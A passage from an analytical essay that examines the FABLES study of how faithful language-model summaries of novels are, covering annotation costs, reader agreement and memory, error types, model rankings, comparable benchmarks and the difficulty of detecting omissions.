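|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | about 19-fold | 8 cents |
| 5-fold | about 56-fold | 2.6 cents |
| 10-fold | about 320-fold | half a cent |
| 13-fold | about 610-fold | a quarter of a cent |

The lowest price, a quarter of a cent, is probably too low for novels, because none of the five tests involves reading a long text. A science question is short, so much of the cost comes from the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and a newer model can save money by writing less. When a model judges a claim against a novel, most of the cost comes from reading the novel, which stays the same length. To reach the lowest price, a provider would have to charge about 2.5 cents per million tokens of input. The 2024 bills work out to around $15 per million for Claude 3 Opus and $10 for GPT-4 Turbo.

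It is safer to start from the price of the particular model:

cost of one verdict ≈ tokens in the book × price per input token

For an average FABLES novel of 121,467 tokens, a model priced at $1 per million tokens costs about 12 cents per claim, and one priced at 10 cents per million costs a little over 1 cent. Any reasoning the model writes costs extra.

These falling prices are also for a fixed level of performance. A checker about as good as Claude 3 Opus was in 2024 has become much cheaper, but Opus was not good enough to replace the readers. According to *The Price of Progress*, the cost of running the best models of the day has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, partly because they do more reasoning for each answer. Someone who wants the most accurate checker available may therefore save much less than the table suggests.

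Generating summaries has become cheaper since 2024, but readers' time has not. If Kim and colleagues repeated their study in 2026 with new novels and the same rates of pay, the readers would again cost $5,200. Model fees for summaries as good as the old ones would be at most about $15, compared with $288 in 2024.

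## How far the readers' verdicts can be trusted

Kim and colleagues checked the readers' verdicts in two ways, each on a small part of their data. They compared one reader's verdicts with another's and looked for readers who contradicted themselves. The results were good, but neither check can reveal a mistake that every reader makes.

### What a second reader's agreement means

For two of the 26 books, Kim and colleagues hired a second person who had read them. This gave them two verdicts on 115 claims, under 4% of the total. The verdicts matched for 105 of those claims, or 91.3%.

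Agreement is easy to reach when most claims are faithful. Suppose two people who have never opened the book each mark nine claims in ten as faithful, picking them at random. They will still agree on 82% of the claims (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two people always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. Kim and colleagues report a kappa of 0.621, which is possible only if chance agreement was about 77%:

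(0.913 − 0.77) ÷ (1 − 0.77) ≈ 0.62

If verdicts count simply as accepting or rejecting a claim, the same figures imply that both readers accepted about 95 claims, both rejected about 10, and they split on the other 10. The readers therefore agreed least about the claims that matter most in a search for errors, since both rejected only about half of the roughly 20 claims that at least one of them rejected.

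The 91.3% agreement rate may also be too high for the whole collection. Across all 26 books, readers accepted 77% of the claims and divided the rest among the other three verdicts, which puts chance agreement at about 61%. With the same kappa, two readers would then agree on about 85% of claims. Even if these two books were typical, a sample of only 115 claims leaves a margin of error from about 85% to 95%.

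### Consistent readers can still be wrong

The second check tested whether readers gave the same verdict when they met the same claim twice. Different models often made the same claim about a book in different words. For example, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus both wrote that Aurora, in Hannah Grace's romance *Wildfire*, suffers because her father takes little interest in her. Kim and colleagues picked five books at random and compared the first and last summaries that each reader had judged. Of the 127 claims in the first summaries, 46 had a match in the last ones, and the readers gave the same verdict both times for every match.

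They had judged three other summaries in between, at around two hours each, so their consistency is good evidence that they were not choosing labels carelessly, but it doesn't show that the labels were correct. In the imaginary Titanic novel, Ines never forgives her sister. A reader who remembers them reconciling will wrongly accept that they did in every summary that claims it, and will look consistent. Claims that two models both make are also likely to concern a book's main events, so the check provides little evidence about minor details.

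### Why other studies report higher agreement

Two other studies asked people to judge statements about whole books they had read, and both report better agreement than FABLES. For NoCha, Karpinska and colleagues hired one new reader for each of six books to label claims that other readers had written. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. For PRELUDE, Yu and colleagues had annotators judge invented prequels to well-known novels, and they report a kappa of 0.78 after training.

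| Study | What people judged | Same verdict | Expected by chance | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Claims taken from summaries | 91.3% | about 77% | 0.62 (kappa) |
| Yu and colleagues | Invented prequels | about 89% (estimate) | about 50% | 0.78 (kappa) |
| Karpinska and colleagues | Claims written by readers | 97.4% (148 of 152) | about 50% | 0.96 (alpha) |

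The estimate for PRELUDE assumes that its kappa refers to the two main labels, "consistent" and "contradict". People probably agreed slightly less often in PRELUDE than in FABLES, but PRELUDE's kappa is higher because its two labels were almost equally common, which made chance agreement much lower.

NoCha did better on both measures, mainly because its claims were meant to be clear-cut. A writer changed a fact about the book to make a false claim. Two of the researchers then reviewed every pair of true and false claims and discussed with the writer anything that seemed subjective or incorrect. Seeing the two claims side by side also made it easier to notice when both could be true.

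Kim and colleagues could not choose their claims in this way, because they had to judge whatever the models had written. A NoCha writer might claim that Ines finds her sister in Boston when she finds her in Chicago, and anyone who knows the book can tell that the claim is false. A model might write that Ines comes to terms with her loss, and two careful readers could disagree about that. NoCha shows that people who have read a novel can judge clear claims about it almost without error, but its 97.4% figure can't be taken as the accuracy of the verdicts in FABLES.

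The PRELUDE annotators also worked under stricter rules. Yu and colleagues found in a trial that people explained away contradictions by imagining an event between the prequel and the start of the novel, so they told annotators to assume that nothing had happened in between. Annotators were also told to treat what characters say as true unless the book later exposes it as a lie. Even with these rules, they sometimes disagreed because the novel's author had left something ambiguous.

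### One judge for most claims

More than 96% of the claims in FABLES had only one judge, so the verdicts on a typical book's 120 or so claims all depend on the same person's memory, care and strictness. FABLES also relied on the readers' own word that they had read the books. Their reasons and quotations are some evidence that they had, since it would be hard to explain what Roman's father really does without knowing the story. But someone who had only skimmed a book could still find plausible quotations for many claims, because the full text was on the screen.

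A reader's strictness matters most for claims that are partly true. One reader might mark a claim with a small error as faithful, while another marks it as partly supported. Readers told Kim and colleagues that partly supported claims were difficult to judge and needed more detailed support. The researchers left these claims out when they later tested automatic checkers, because they considered the label more subjective. If all 417 partly supported claims had counted as faithful, the overall score would have risen from 77% to 90%. Claude 3 Opus would still have come first, but its lead over GPT-4 would have shrunk from 13 percentage points to about 3.

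Comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores themselves, because the same reader judged all five summaries of a book. A strict reader lowers all five models' scores, so strictness affects the ranking much less than it would if a different reader judged each model.

### What people remember of a novel

The instructions assumed that readers could judge most claims without rereading the book, but whether they could depends on how well people remember novels. Stanhope, Cohen and Conway (1993), in *Very long‐term retention of a novel*, tested 140 former students who had studied Charles Dickens's *Hard Times* at university between 3 and 39 months earlier.

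The students' memory of the characters declined rapidly in the first few months and then levelled off. They forgot names faster than roles, so a student might remember that there was a factory owner but not his name. They judged whether statements about the plot were true more accurately for important events than for unimportant ones. Their confidence also fell over time, and Stanhope and colleagues found that the students generally judged the accuracy of their own answers correctly.

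Memory for other subjects follows a similar pattern. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope (1991), in *On the Very Long-Term Retention of Knowledge Acquired Through Formal Education*, tested 373 former students of a cognitive psychology course. Their memory of the material declined over the first 36 months and then stabilized.

The FABLES readers judged the summaries in early 2024. Of their 26 books, 24 had come out since January 2023, so most readers had finished them no more than a little over a year earlier. That period includes the months when the students' memory of *Hard Times* declined fastest. The students may also have known their novel better, since they had studied it and written an essay about it, while the FABLES readers had read theirs for pleasure.

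The FABLES readers, however, had the text in front of them. They could look up a forgotten name in seconds, and if they could tell when they were unsure as well as the students could, they would often have known when to look. Searching helps less when a reader has entirely forgotten a small event or confidently misremembers it. The readers' verdicts are therefore probably most reliable on the main plot and least reliable on minor incidents.

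PRELUDE has more direct evidence of such lapses. Yu and colleagues gave 100 prequels to three new people who knew the books, and whose answers matched the established labels 82% of the time. When the researchers looked into the disagreements, they could settle most of them. Usually someone had overlooked information in the book because they were tired after a long session or their memory had failed. Judging a prequel is harder than judging most claims from a summary, so the FABLES readers probably made fewer mistakes. But they also worked for long stretches, about 11 hours per book.

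### What the quotations can prove

Kim and colleagues also examined how well the quotations for unfaithful claims covered the reasons that readers had given. They give two figures for complete coverage, 51.6% in the text and 56.1% in a table. The second is probably right, because only that figure adds up to 100% with the other categories:

| Did the quotations cover the reader's reasons? | Share of cases |
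|---|---|
| Completely | 56.1% |
| Partly | 34.7% |
| No, they were irrelevant | 1.5% |
| No quotation | 7.7% |

This is less serious than it looks, because a reader can be right to reject a claim and still have nothing to quote. If a summary invents a quarrel between Ines and the captain, the reader can't quote a passage to show that it never happened. In all the cases without a quotation, and in 56% of those with partial coverage, the reader had found nothing in the book that either supported or contradicted the claim. Together these make up about 27% of the total. In about another 17%, the quotations were irrelevant or incomplete for some other reason.

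Even a complete set of quotations may not convince an outsider. Claims give people's full names, but the quoted passages often contain only "he" or "she", and a reader would have to copy much more of the book to make clear who is meant. Kim and colleagues found that the quotations often gave people who had not read the book too little context to reach a verdict. The quotations are more useful to another person who has read the book and can recognize the scene.

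The verdicts on themes are the hardest to check, because readers had struggled to find quotations to support them. If a second reader disagreed that a novel was about resilience, no quotation would show which reader was right.

### Mistakes that several people miss together

A second reader for every book would have caught many of the mistakes made by a single reader, but two readers can also miss the same error. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues tested how often this happens by having several groups check the same summaries in different ways. They used 32 short stories, averaging 767 words, that amateur writers had posted on Reddit. Three models summarized each story, giving 96 summaries.

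The verdicts depended heavily on who was judging. In a first comparison, workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged 97% of the summaries faithful. Freelancers from Upwork, where Kim and colleagues also found their readers, judged 64% faithful, and the researchers themselves judged 45% faithful.

Subbiah and colleagues then compared three procedures:

- Three Upwork annotators judged every sentence of each summary. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
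- Three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole and discussed their disagreements until they reached a joint verdict. At first, all three had agreed on only 46% of the summaries.
- GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary. Three other Upwork annotators decided whether they agreed with each suggestion and then judged the summary.

The sentence-by-sentence annotators agreed almost perfectly, but they missed errors that the other procedures caught. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.85. This was well above the kappa in FABLES and high enough that many researchers would have treated their labels as the truth. When Subbiah and colleagues combined the errors from all three procedures, after removing false alarms from the third, the share of summaries judged faithful fell from 63.5% to 37.5%.

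| Procedure | Summaries judged faithful | Flawed summaries found, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence by sentence | 63.5% | 35 |
| Researchers, with discussion | 55% | 43 |
| With suggestions from GPT-4 | 32% | 50 |
| All three combined | 37.5% | 60 |

Each procedure also found flawed summaries that both of the others missed. The sentence-by-sentence annotators found two, the researchers found four, and the annotators with suggestions from GPT-4 found six. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband then insults her, but the summary attributes both actions to the same man. Only the annotators with suggestions caught this error. The errors that all three procedures found tended to concern the main events, while the others often involved small details or slight changes of meaning.

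GPT-4's suggestions also caused mistakes. In one story, a woman curses a man, and his child, Hope, suffers the consequences. GPT-4 suggested that the summary was wrong to call Hope a victim of the curse, and the annotators agreed because the father had been the target. But Hope says in the story that the woman cursed her to this life. In total, the annotators who saw suggestions rejected about 15 summaries in which the researchers found no real error.

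The main finding, that people can agree closely and still miss the same errors, very probably applies to readers of whole books too. The StorySumm annotators worked with stories of a page or two. FABLES readers had to rely on their memory of a novel more than a hundred times as long, so they probably overlooked at least as much. The types of error that people missed also fit the findings on *Hard Times*, where memory was weaker for unimportant events. This suggests that the faithfulness scores in FABLES are somewhat too high.

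The size of the effect in StorySumm does not carry over to FABLES. Subbiah and colleagues counted a summary as unfaithful if it had a single error, and their summaries averaged only 139 words. By that standard, the FABLES readers had already rejected nearly every summary, since Kim and colleagues found at most five of 130 to be fully faithful. The StorySumm percentages don't show how many individual false claims the FABLES readers missed, which is the number that matters for FABLES. StorySumm also told annotators to ignore comments on a story's themes, so its results don't cover the most subjective claims in FABLES. The FABLES readers judged claims without suggestions from a model, so they were not at risk of being misled by them.

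### When one claim contains several facts

People may also accept a statement that is mostly right. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied this in existing collections of human labels, none of them about novels. The usual rule counts a summary as unfaithful if even one sentence is false. Five language models judged each sentence, and human verdicts on whole summaries often matched the average of these judgments better than they matched the strict rule. People seemed to accept summaries in which most sentences were right.

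That problem affects FABLES less, because its readers judged individual claims. But a single claim can still contain several facts. One claim about *Divine Rivals* is that a soldier saves Iris during the attack on Avalon Bluff, and that she later realizes he is her brother Forest. A reader who clearly remembers the rescue might not notice if the summary had put it in the wrong town.

Zhang and colleagues tested this too, with about 10,000 summary sentences that people had labelled individually. A model split each sentence into about five smaller statements, and the same five models checked each statement against the source. The human labels again matched the average more closely than the strict rule, in all ten comparisons (five models on two collections). All five models rejected at least one of the smaller statements in 13.9% of the sentences that people had called faithful in one collection,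 and in 9.8% in the other.

However, the models were often wrong. The researchers checked ten of these sentences from each collection and confirmed errors in four from one and five from the other. One sentence referred to Resolution 20-0386 when the source had 21-0386. False alarms also weaken the comparison between the average and the strict rule, because a single false alarm makes a correct sentence fail the strict rule.

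Taken at face value, the confirmed cases suggest that about 5% of the sentences people accepted contained an error they had missed. This estimate is very rough because it depends on 20 sentences. It also counts only errors that all five models flagged. If FABLES readers had missed errors at the same rate, about 120 of the 2,422 claims they accepted would be wrong in some detail, and the overall faithfulness score would fall from 77% to 73%. The true effect may be smaller, because FABLES readers could mark a claim as partly supported and did so 417 times, though that option helps only if the reader notices the wrong detail.

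## The false claims that readers caught

Of the 3,158 claims in FABLES, readers marked 76.7% as faithful, 13.2% as partly supported, 7.9% as unfaithful and 2.2% as impossible to verify. An average summary made 24 claims, of which about two were unfaithful and another three only partly supported. In the worst summaries, up to two thirds of the claims were unfaithful or partly supported.

### How the five models ranked

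Claude 3 Opus came first by a wide margin, and Mixtral came last:

| Model, as of February 2024 | Largest chunk, in tokens | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
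| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

The figures for Claude leave out two books for which it failed to produce a summary. Those failures account for 11 of its 23 unfaithful claims. Including them lowers its faithfulness score to 88.9%, which is still the highest.

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo have almost the same score, but a larger share of GPT-4 Turbo's claims were completely false. Someone who cares more about made-up claims than small errors would rank GPT-4 clearly higher.

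Because the chunk sizes differed, only the comparison between GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral is fair. Claude's lead may come partly from processing most of the novels whole, and Kim and colleagues did not test it with small chunks. But large chunks alone did not ensure better results, since GPT-4 Turbo did no better with 100,000 tokens at a time than GPT-4 did with 2,048.

The lower places in the ranking may also be less certain than they look. *VeriTrail* (2025), which describes a way to trace false statements back through a model's intermediate summaries, used 22 of the same books with newly generated final summaries. It found that 12% of the claims from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 14% of those from GPT-4 were not fully supported. The corresponding figures in FABLES, counting every verdict except "faithful", are about 28% and 22%. A difference in how the two studies applied their labels could explain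 why the newer figures are lower overall. It would less easily explain why GPT-4's lead disappeared, if GPT-4 was really much more faithful.

All five models are several generations old, so the ranking is weak evidence about their successors. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) studied summaries of 150 novels by nine newer models, but it examined which parts of a book the summaries emphasized and did not count false claims.

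### What the errors were about

Kim and colleagues classified 205 of the unfaithful claims by subject. They left out the other 40 or so because the readers' explanations were not clear enough.

| Subject | Share | What a summary claimed | Why the reader rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of a character, relationship or place | 38.6% | The magic of the royal fae in *Viciously Yours* appears after 25 years | They are born with it, and it reaches full strength at 25 |
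| Event | 31.5% | In *Yellowface*, Patricia Liu finds out that June has sold her daughter Athena's manuscript, and confronts her | Patricia never confronts June |
| Cause or motive | 11.2% | In *She Is a Haunting*, a love story makes Jade curious about the house | A dream makes her curious |
| High-level description | 11.2% | *Modern Divination* is non-linear and switches between worlds or viewpoints | It is linear and almost entirely from Aurelia's point of view |
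| Thoughts and feelings | 7.5% | In *Pet*, Justine feels guilty about Amy's death | She doesn't |

These are shares of the roughly 320 subject labels on the 205 claims, since a claim that made several statements could have several labels. If no claim has the same label twice, about 60% of the claims contained a false state and about half contained a false event.

Most of the errors therefore concern events and the relationships between characters. Many are close to the truth. The fae, for example, do have magic, and something does change when they turn 25, so someone who vaguely remembers the book could easily accept the claim.

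The most recent collection of false summaries of novels uses a different list. Researchers at East China Normal University, the video company iQIYI and other institutions built *LongNovel* (2026) from Chinese novels and chapters of English ones, with eight types of error:

- a wrong person or thing
- a wrong number
- a wrong relationship
- a reversed meaning
- a wrong event
- a wrong time
- a wrong cause
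- an invented event

This list has no separate type for feelings or for the way a story is told, which together make up almost a fifth of the labels in FABLES. It also can't show which errors are common, because models inserted many of the errors into summaries that people had written, and the researchers kept the types in balance. FABLES is better evidence of how often each kind of error occurs, at least for models from early 2024.

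FABLES can only include errors that readers noticed. It has no category for wrong numbers or dates, which could mean that the models rarely got them wrong, or that few readers remember such details well enough to notice mistakes.

### How readers refuted them

Kim and colleagues also classified the errors by the reasoning that readers used to reject them:

- **Indirect reasoning (50.2%).** The reader combined several parts of the book or noticed that nothing in it supported the claim. A summary of *The Guest* stated that Alex and Jack bond over their shared experiences. The reader replied that they have none, because Jack comes from a rich and privileged family and Alex clearly does not live like that.
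- **Direct evidence (36.8%).** One statement in the book was enough. Another claim about *The Guest* placed a gathering at Victor's house, but the book states that it is at Helen's.
- **Subjective judgment (7.2%).** A summary of *Divine Rivals* described Forest as torn between protecting his sister Iris and confronting his past actions. The reader did not think he made any real effort to confront them.
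- **Outside information (5.7%).** Claude 3 Opus called *Wildfire* the first book in its series. The reader knew that it was the second.

The *Wildfire* claim is a borderline case. In Kim and colleagues' published data, the reader quotes no passage and explains that the book does not mention its place in the series. Even if Claude had got the order right, the claim would therefore have been unfaithful, but a reader might well have accepted it.

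The table below shows how the two classifications combine. Each row gives the reasoning that readers used for one subject.

| Subject | Labels | Direct | Indirect | Subjective | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 101 | 46.5% | 46.5% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Thoughts and feelings | 26 | 42.3% | 50.0% | 7.7% | 0% |
| States | 127 | 39.4% | 48.8% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Causes and motives | 36 | 30.6% | 61.1% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
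| High-level descriptions | 36 | 16.7% | 55.6% | 16.7% | 11.1% |

Readers could refute nearly half of the event errors with a direct statement from the book, but only a sixth of the high-level ones. This makes sense because a novel often states where a party takes place but almost never states that its own narrative is linear. The share of errors that readers refuted by indirect reasoning varied less, staying between 46.5% and 61.1% for every subject. High-level errors stand out mainly because more than a quarter of them depended on opinion or on facts from outside the book. The high-level row has only 36 labels, so each one counts for almost three percentage points.

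A third classification describes how the reader's explanation related to the claim. In 50.5% of cases the explanation contradicted the claim directly, in 30.1% it did so indirectly, and in 19.4% the reader argued only that the book did not support the claim. The share of direct contradictions is higher than the share of errors that one statement in the book could refute, probably because of how readers phrased their reasons. For example, the explanation "Patricia never confronts June" directly contradicts the summary, but the reader knew this from having read *Yellowface*, not from a sentence in the novel that says so.

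The models also differed in the kinds of errors they made. Readers refuted eight of the 12 errors from Claude 3 Opus with direct evidence, and never had to rely on a lack of support. Refuting 68% of GPT-4's errors took indirect reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest share of claims that lacked support, at 40.8%. That share may partly reflect one summary in which the model invented a storyline after processing the author's social media links at the back of the book.

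A dozen errors from Claude are too few to show that the errors of better models are always this easy to refute. In StorySumm, which uses short stories, Subbiah and colleagues found instead that newer models tended to make errors that were harder to detect. The three annotators who checked summaries sentence by sentence all agreed on an error in four of the five flawed summaries from ChatGPT, but in only two of the nine from the newer GPT-4, though these samples are also tiny.

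### Errors that the nearest passage cannot settle

Someone who has not read *The Guest* could probably judge the claim about the gathering from the nearest passage, meaning the page or so that best matches the claim. That passage would describe the gathering and might well mention that the house was Helen's. Several other kinds of error are harder to catch this way.

The claimed confrontation between Patricia and June in *Yellowface* never happens. The nearest passage might be a scene in which the two women talk. If they have no confrontation in it, that shows only that they don't have one on that page. To call the claim false, a careful person would have to rule out a confrontation in every other scene with the two women, and any later report of a quarrel. Someone who has finished the book can do this from memory, because a confrontation would have changed the story.

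A summary may also give a character an unsupported trait. One claim described Maggie, a retired intelligence officer in *The Spy Coast*, as a skilled assassin, but the reader objected that nothing in the book really supported this. A passage about her old job could make the claim look plausible, since spies in thrillers sometimes kill people. Searching for the word "assassin" might not help, because another reader comment mentions a different character, an assassin who murders a man in Bangkok, and finding that scene would not show whether Maggie had ever done the same.

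Invented motives cause a similar problem. In one summary of *Fairytale of New York*, Charlie discovers that a man called Harry has been unfaithful, and goes back to the city to confront him and to pursue a relationship with another man. The reader wrote that Charlie was not there to confront Harry. If the nearest passage shows Charlie arriving in New York, it will confirm the journey but may not reveal the reason for it.

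Late revelations can make an earlier passage misleading. A summary of *The Spy Coast* stated that Phillip Hardwicke, a businessman believed to be dead, turns out to be alive. According to the reader, it is Bella Hardwicke who turns out to be alive. A passage from before the revelation might confirm only that people believe Phillip is dead, without showing whether he is. The scene of the revelation would be much more useful, since it would show that the summary had probably confused two members of the family. A strict judge would still want to check that Phillip does not also return later. Catching this kind of error depends mostly on finding the right page, and less on knowing the entire book.

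One of the short stories in StorySumm shows the same problem. Its narrator asks a woman to be his valentine, and she agrees. "Her heart was mine," he says. A summary described him as someone who dreams of finding love, which fits the opening, but by the end he has killed her and cut out her heart to eat it. Subbiah and colleagues report that the sentence-by-sentence annotators missed this error, although they had the complete story and it is very short. People who have the ending evidently don't always use it to reconsider the beginning.

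Claims about a novel's structure are the clearest case. The reader of *Modern Divination* called the book linear and *almost* exclusively from Aurelia's point of view, which suggests there are a few exceptions. If someone searched the book for evidence that it switches viewpoints and found one of those exceptions, the summary would seem to be right. They would have to know how the other chapters are narrated to see that the passage is unusual.

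In each of these cases, a suspicious person could still reject the claim because the passage didn't support it. They would often be right, but they would also reject many faithful claims whose support was elsewhere in the book. Karpinska and colleagues saw this when they gave GPT-4o only the five excerpts that best matched each claim in NoCha. It rejected most claims, so it correctly labelled 90.0% of the false ones but only 33.7% of the true ones. With 50 excerpts, it correctly labelled 79.6% of the false claims and 65.7% of the true ones. A judge needs the whole book to distinguish a claim with no support from one whose support is on another page.

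### Would people who had not read the books have missed these errors?

FABLES had no comparison group of people who judged the same claims without having read the books, so it does not show that only someone who had read the whole book could have caught half of the errors. The readers also had the full text on the screen, so it is impossible to tell which errors they caught from memory and which they found by searching.

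The reasoning labels are weaker evidence than they look because they describe how many steps an argument takes, not how much of the book someone has to know. An indirect argument may combine two facts from the same page. Direct evidence can also be far from the scene in question. For example, a summary of *The Spy Coast* called Maggie's relationship with a doctor named Danny a brief affair, and the reader replied that the book directly states that they are married. Refuting the claim takes only one step, but a person who was given a passage about their early days in Bangkok could easily miss the error.

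The labels also depend on the explanation each reader wrote. A reader who knows the whole story might explain at length why Alex and Jack have nothing in common, even if a single sentence in the book would have settled the matter. Kim and colleagues do not report how often two people would choose the same reasoning label.

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) gives good reason to doubt such labels. It compared people who had read a text with people who had only skimmed it, using 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that averaged about 5,000 tokens. The skimmers read the question first, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more to choose one of four answers. Most skimmers chose wrongly on about half of the questions. In a separate check on 367 questions, the majority answer of three people who had read the text was right 93.5% of the time.

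The people who had read the texts also estimated how much of the text each question required. They thought that at least a third of it was necessary for 26.1% of the questions that the skimmers got wrong, but also for 21.7% of those that the skimmers got right. Their estimates therefore barely predicted which questions the skimmers would fail. The readers also hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.12). If people can't reliably estimate this for a text of a few thousand words, their estimates for a novel deserve some caution, including the NoCha readers' estimate that 47.9% of a sample of claim pairs required the whole book.

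QuALITY shows that comparing readers with skimmers is practical and that the difference can be large. Its figures don't carry over to summaries, however, because its question writers earned bonuses for questions that skimmers got wrong, while the plot errors in a machine-written summary aren't designed to be hard to find.

A search program picked out 50 excerpts for each claim in NoCha, on average about 17% of the book. Given these excerpts, GPT-4o labelled both claims correctly in 11 of the 15 pairs that readers thought one or two sentences could settle, but in only 24 of the 58 (41%) that they thought needed the whole book. This is some indirect evidence that some claims depend on passages scattered widely through the book. But guessing would get only 25% of pairs right, so a fraction of the book was probably enough for some of those 58 pairs.

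On about 350 directly comparable pairs, GPT-4o got 58.2% right with the whole book and 51.0% with the 50 excerpts. That difference is small if the whole book matters so much, and the likely reason is that GPT-4o did not use the full text very well in 2024. Kim and colleagues also found that a model given only the readers' quotations did worse than one given the whole book. All these experiments measure the abilities of particular models, and a person with the same excerpts might do much better or worse.

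The newest results are mixed. *LongNovel* argues that its errors require checking across chapters, and tests this with a program that cuts each summary into short pieces and matches each piece with a stretch of the story. With texts of 100,000 tokens, GPT-5.2-chat scored 0.75 on the matched pieces and 0.74 on the full text, where guessing scores 0.5. DeepSeek-v3 fell from 0.67 to 0.50. Local passages therefore worked as well as the whole text, at least for GPT-5.2-chat. This may reflect the collection more than novels in general, because many of its false summaries were made by changing a name, number or other detail in a good summary. Such errors usually contradict a particular passage, which makes them more like the gathering at Helen's house than the confrontation that never happened.

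Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) go further in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, arguing that people who judge from memory can verify only surface-level content and struggle with fine details. In their method, a model receives a whole novel and answers a question about one chunk of about 4,000 tokens. GPT-4o then checks the answer against that chunk. Its judgments matched those of three graduate students more than 90% of the time.

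Their criticism is fair for small details, which people forget quickly. But the method works because every question comes from a known chunk, so the researchers know where to look for the answer. No single chunk can show that a confrontation never happens. A reader's memory is probably better evidence than a single chunk for whether two characters ever made up, though the chunk is probably better for the colour of a coat.

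A direct test would give the same claims to people with different amounts of the book. It could use the 205 classified errors from FABLES and an equal number of faithful claims about the same novels. Contamination would not matter, since the judges would be people, though they should not have read reviews or summaries of the books. There would need to be three groups:

- people who had not read the novel and received only the passages that a search program picked out for each claim
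- people who had not read the novel but could search the full text for a few minutes
- new readers who had finished the novel before hearing about the study

The new readers are necessary because the original readers' verdicts decided which claims counted as errors. Comparing the other groups with those verdicts would make the original readers look perfect. Someone would also have to examine the disagreements, since people without the book might find errors that the original readers missed.

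The result should include both the share of false claims that each group rejected and the share of faithful claims that it accepted. Otherwise a group could do well by rejecting everything, as GPT-4o nearly did with five excerpts. If the whole book matters as much as the labels suggest, the new readers should do much better than people with a few passages on events that never happen and on narrative structure, but hardly better on errors such as the wrong house. If both groups did equally well on all these kinds of error, researchers would not need to find people who have read the books.

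There are enough errors for a useful answer about events and states, but barely enough for one about high-level descriptions. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 39 errors per group to reliably distinguish catching 80% of them from catching 50%. FABLES has 36 labels for high-level errors.

Such a test would not be expensive. Three judges per claim in each of the two groups that had not read the books would give 2,460 verdicts. At the original $1.65 each, these would cost about $4,100, and probably less if the judges did not have to collect quotations. The new readers would each judge only about 16 claims per book. They should also be easier to find than in early 2024, because many more people have now had time to read these novels.

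## Omissions, wrong order and misplaced emphasis

A summary can contain only true claims and still misrepresent the book. Suppose a summary of the imaginary Titanic novel has seven true sentences, six about the ship's cabins and menus and one about its safe arrival in New York. Its faithfulness score is 1.0, but readers will think the novel is about a voyage, when most of it is about Ines's search for her sister.

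The order of the sentences can also mislead. Another summary might read, "Ines searches for her sister. She sails to New York on the Titanic." Both sentences are true, but their order suggests that she sails to find her sister. In the novel, she starts searching only after she lands.

Judging claims one at a time can't reveal omissions, wrong order or misplaced emphasis, so the evidence comes from the closing comments that the FABLES readers wrote on each list of claims.

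### Why a gap is hard to find

An omission leaves nothing to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, whereas a suspicious reader can look up a false claim. Mixtral's summary of *Divine Rivals* leaves out that Iris's unknown correspondent is Roman, and someone who doesn't know the book could read the summary several times without suspecting it.

Language models have had trouble noticing missing text, even in simple cases. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, and averaged 2,700 tokens. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71.2 out of 100. When the researchers instead added lines to poems, the three models they tested found nearly all of the added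 lines.

Marking each gap with a placeholder raised the scores by 35.7% on average. Newer models may do much better without this help. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of machine-written clinical notes, explains that placeholders can't help someone who is checking a summary, because inserting one requires already knowing what is missing.

Karkehabadi and colleagues look for omissions by changing the source. They alter one fact, such as changing "three quarters" of primary schools to "two thirds", and measure how much less likely a model is to produce the same summary. The likelihood should fall further if the summary contains the fact. They tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, with a fact included in one summary and left out of the other. Given one summary of each kind, the method picked out the one with the omission about 76% to 83% of the time, depending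 on the model (guessing would give 50%). This fell to about 60% after they corrected for the effect of wording changes alone.

The method also needs someone to choose the fact. This is the hard part in a novel with thousands of facts, because it takes a person who knows which ones matter. A second model might not choose well. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models largely agree with one another about what is important in a text but only weakly with people. It did not test fiction, but one FABLES reader noticed that every summary of *Same Time Next Year* ignored the importance of Sumner's family.

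### What the readers reported

Kim and colleagues sorted the complaints and praise in the 130 comments into categories. They left out Claude 3 Opus's two failed summaries, so the percentages cover the other 128:

| Comment | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something important is missing | 52.0% | 80.8% | 65.4% | 84.6% | 65.4% |
| A key event is missing | 33.3% | 57.7% | 38.5% | 65.4% | 38.5% |
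| Events are in the wrong order | 33.3% | 36.0% | 46.2% | 50.0% | 61.5% |
| Too much emphasis on minor matters | 20.8% | 34.6% | 19.2% | 30.8% | 46.2% |
| Too little emphasis on important ones | 12.5% | 23.1% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 34.6% |
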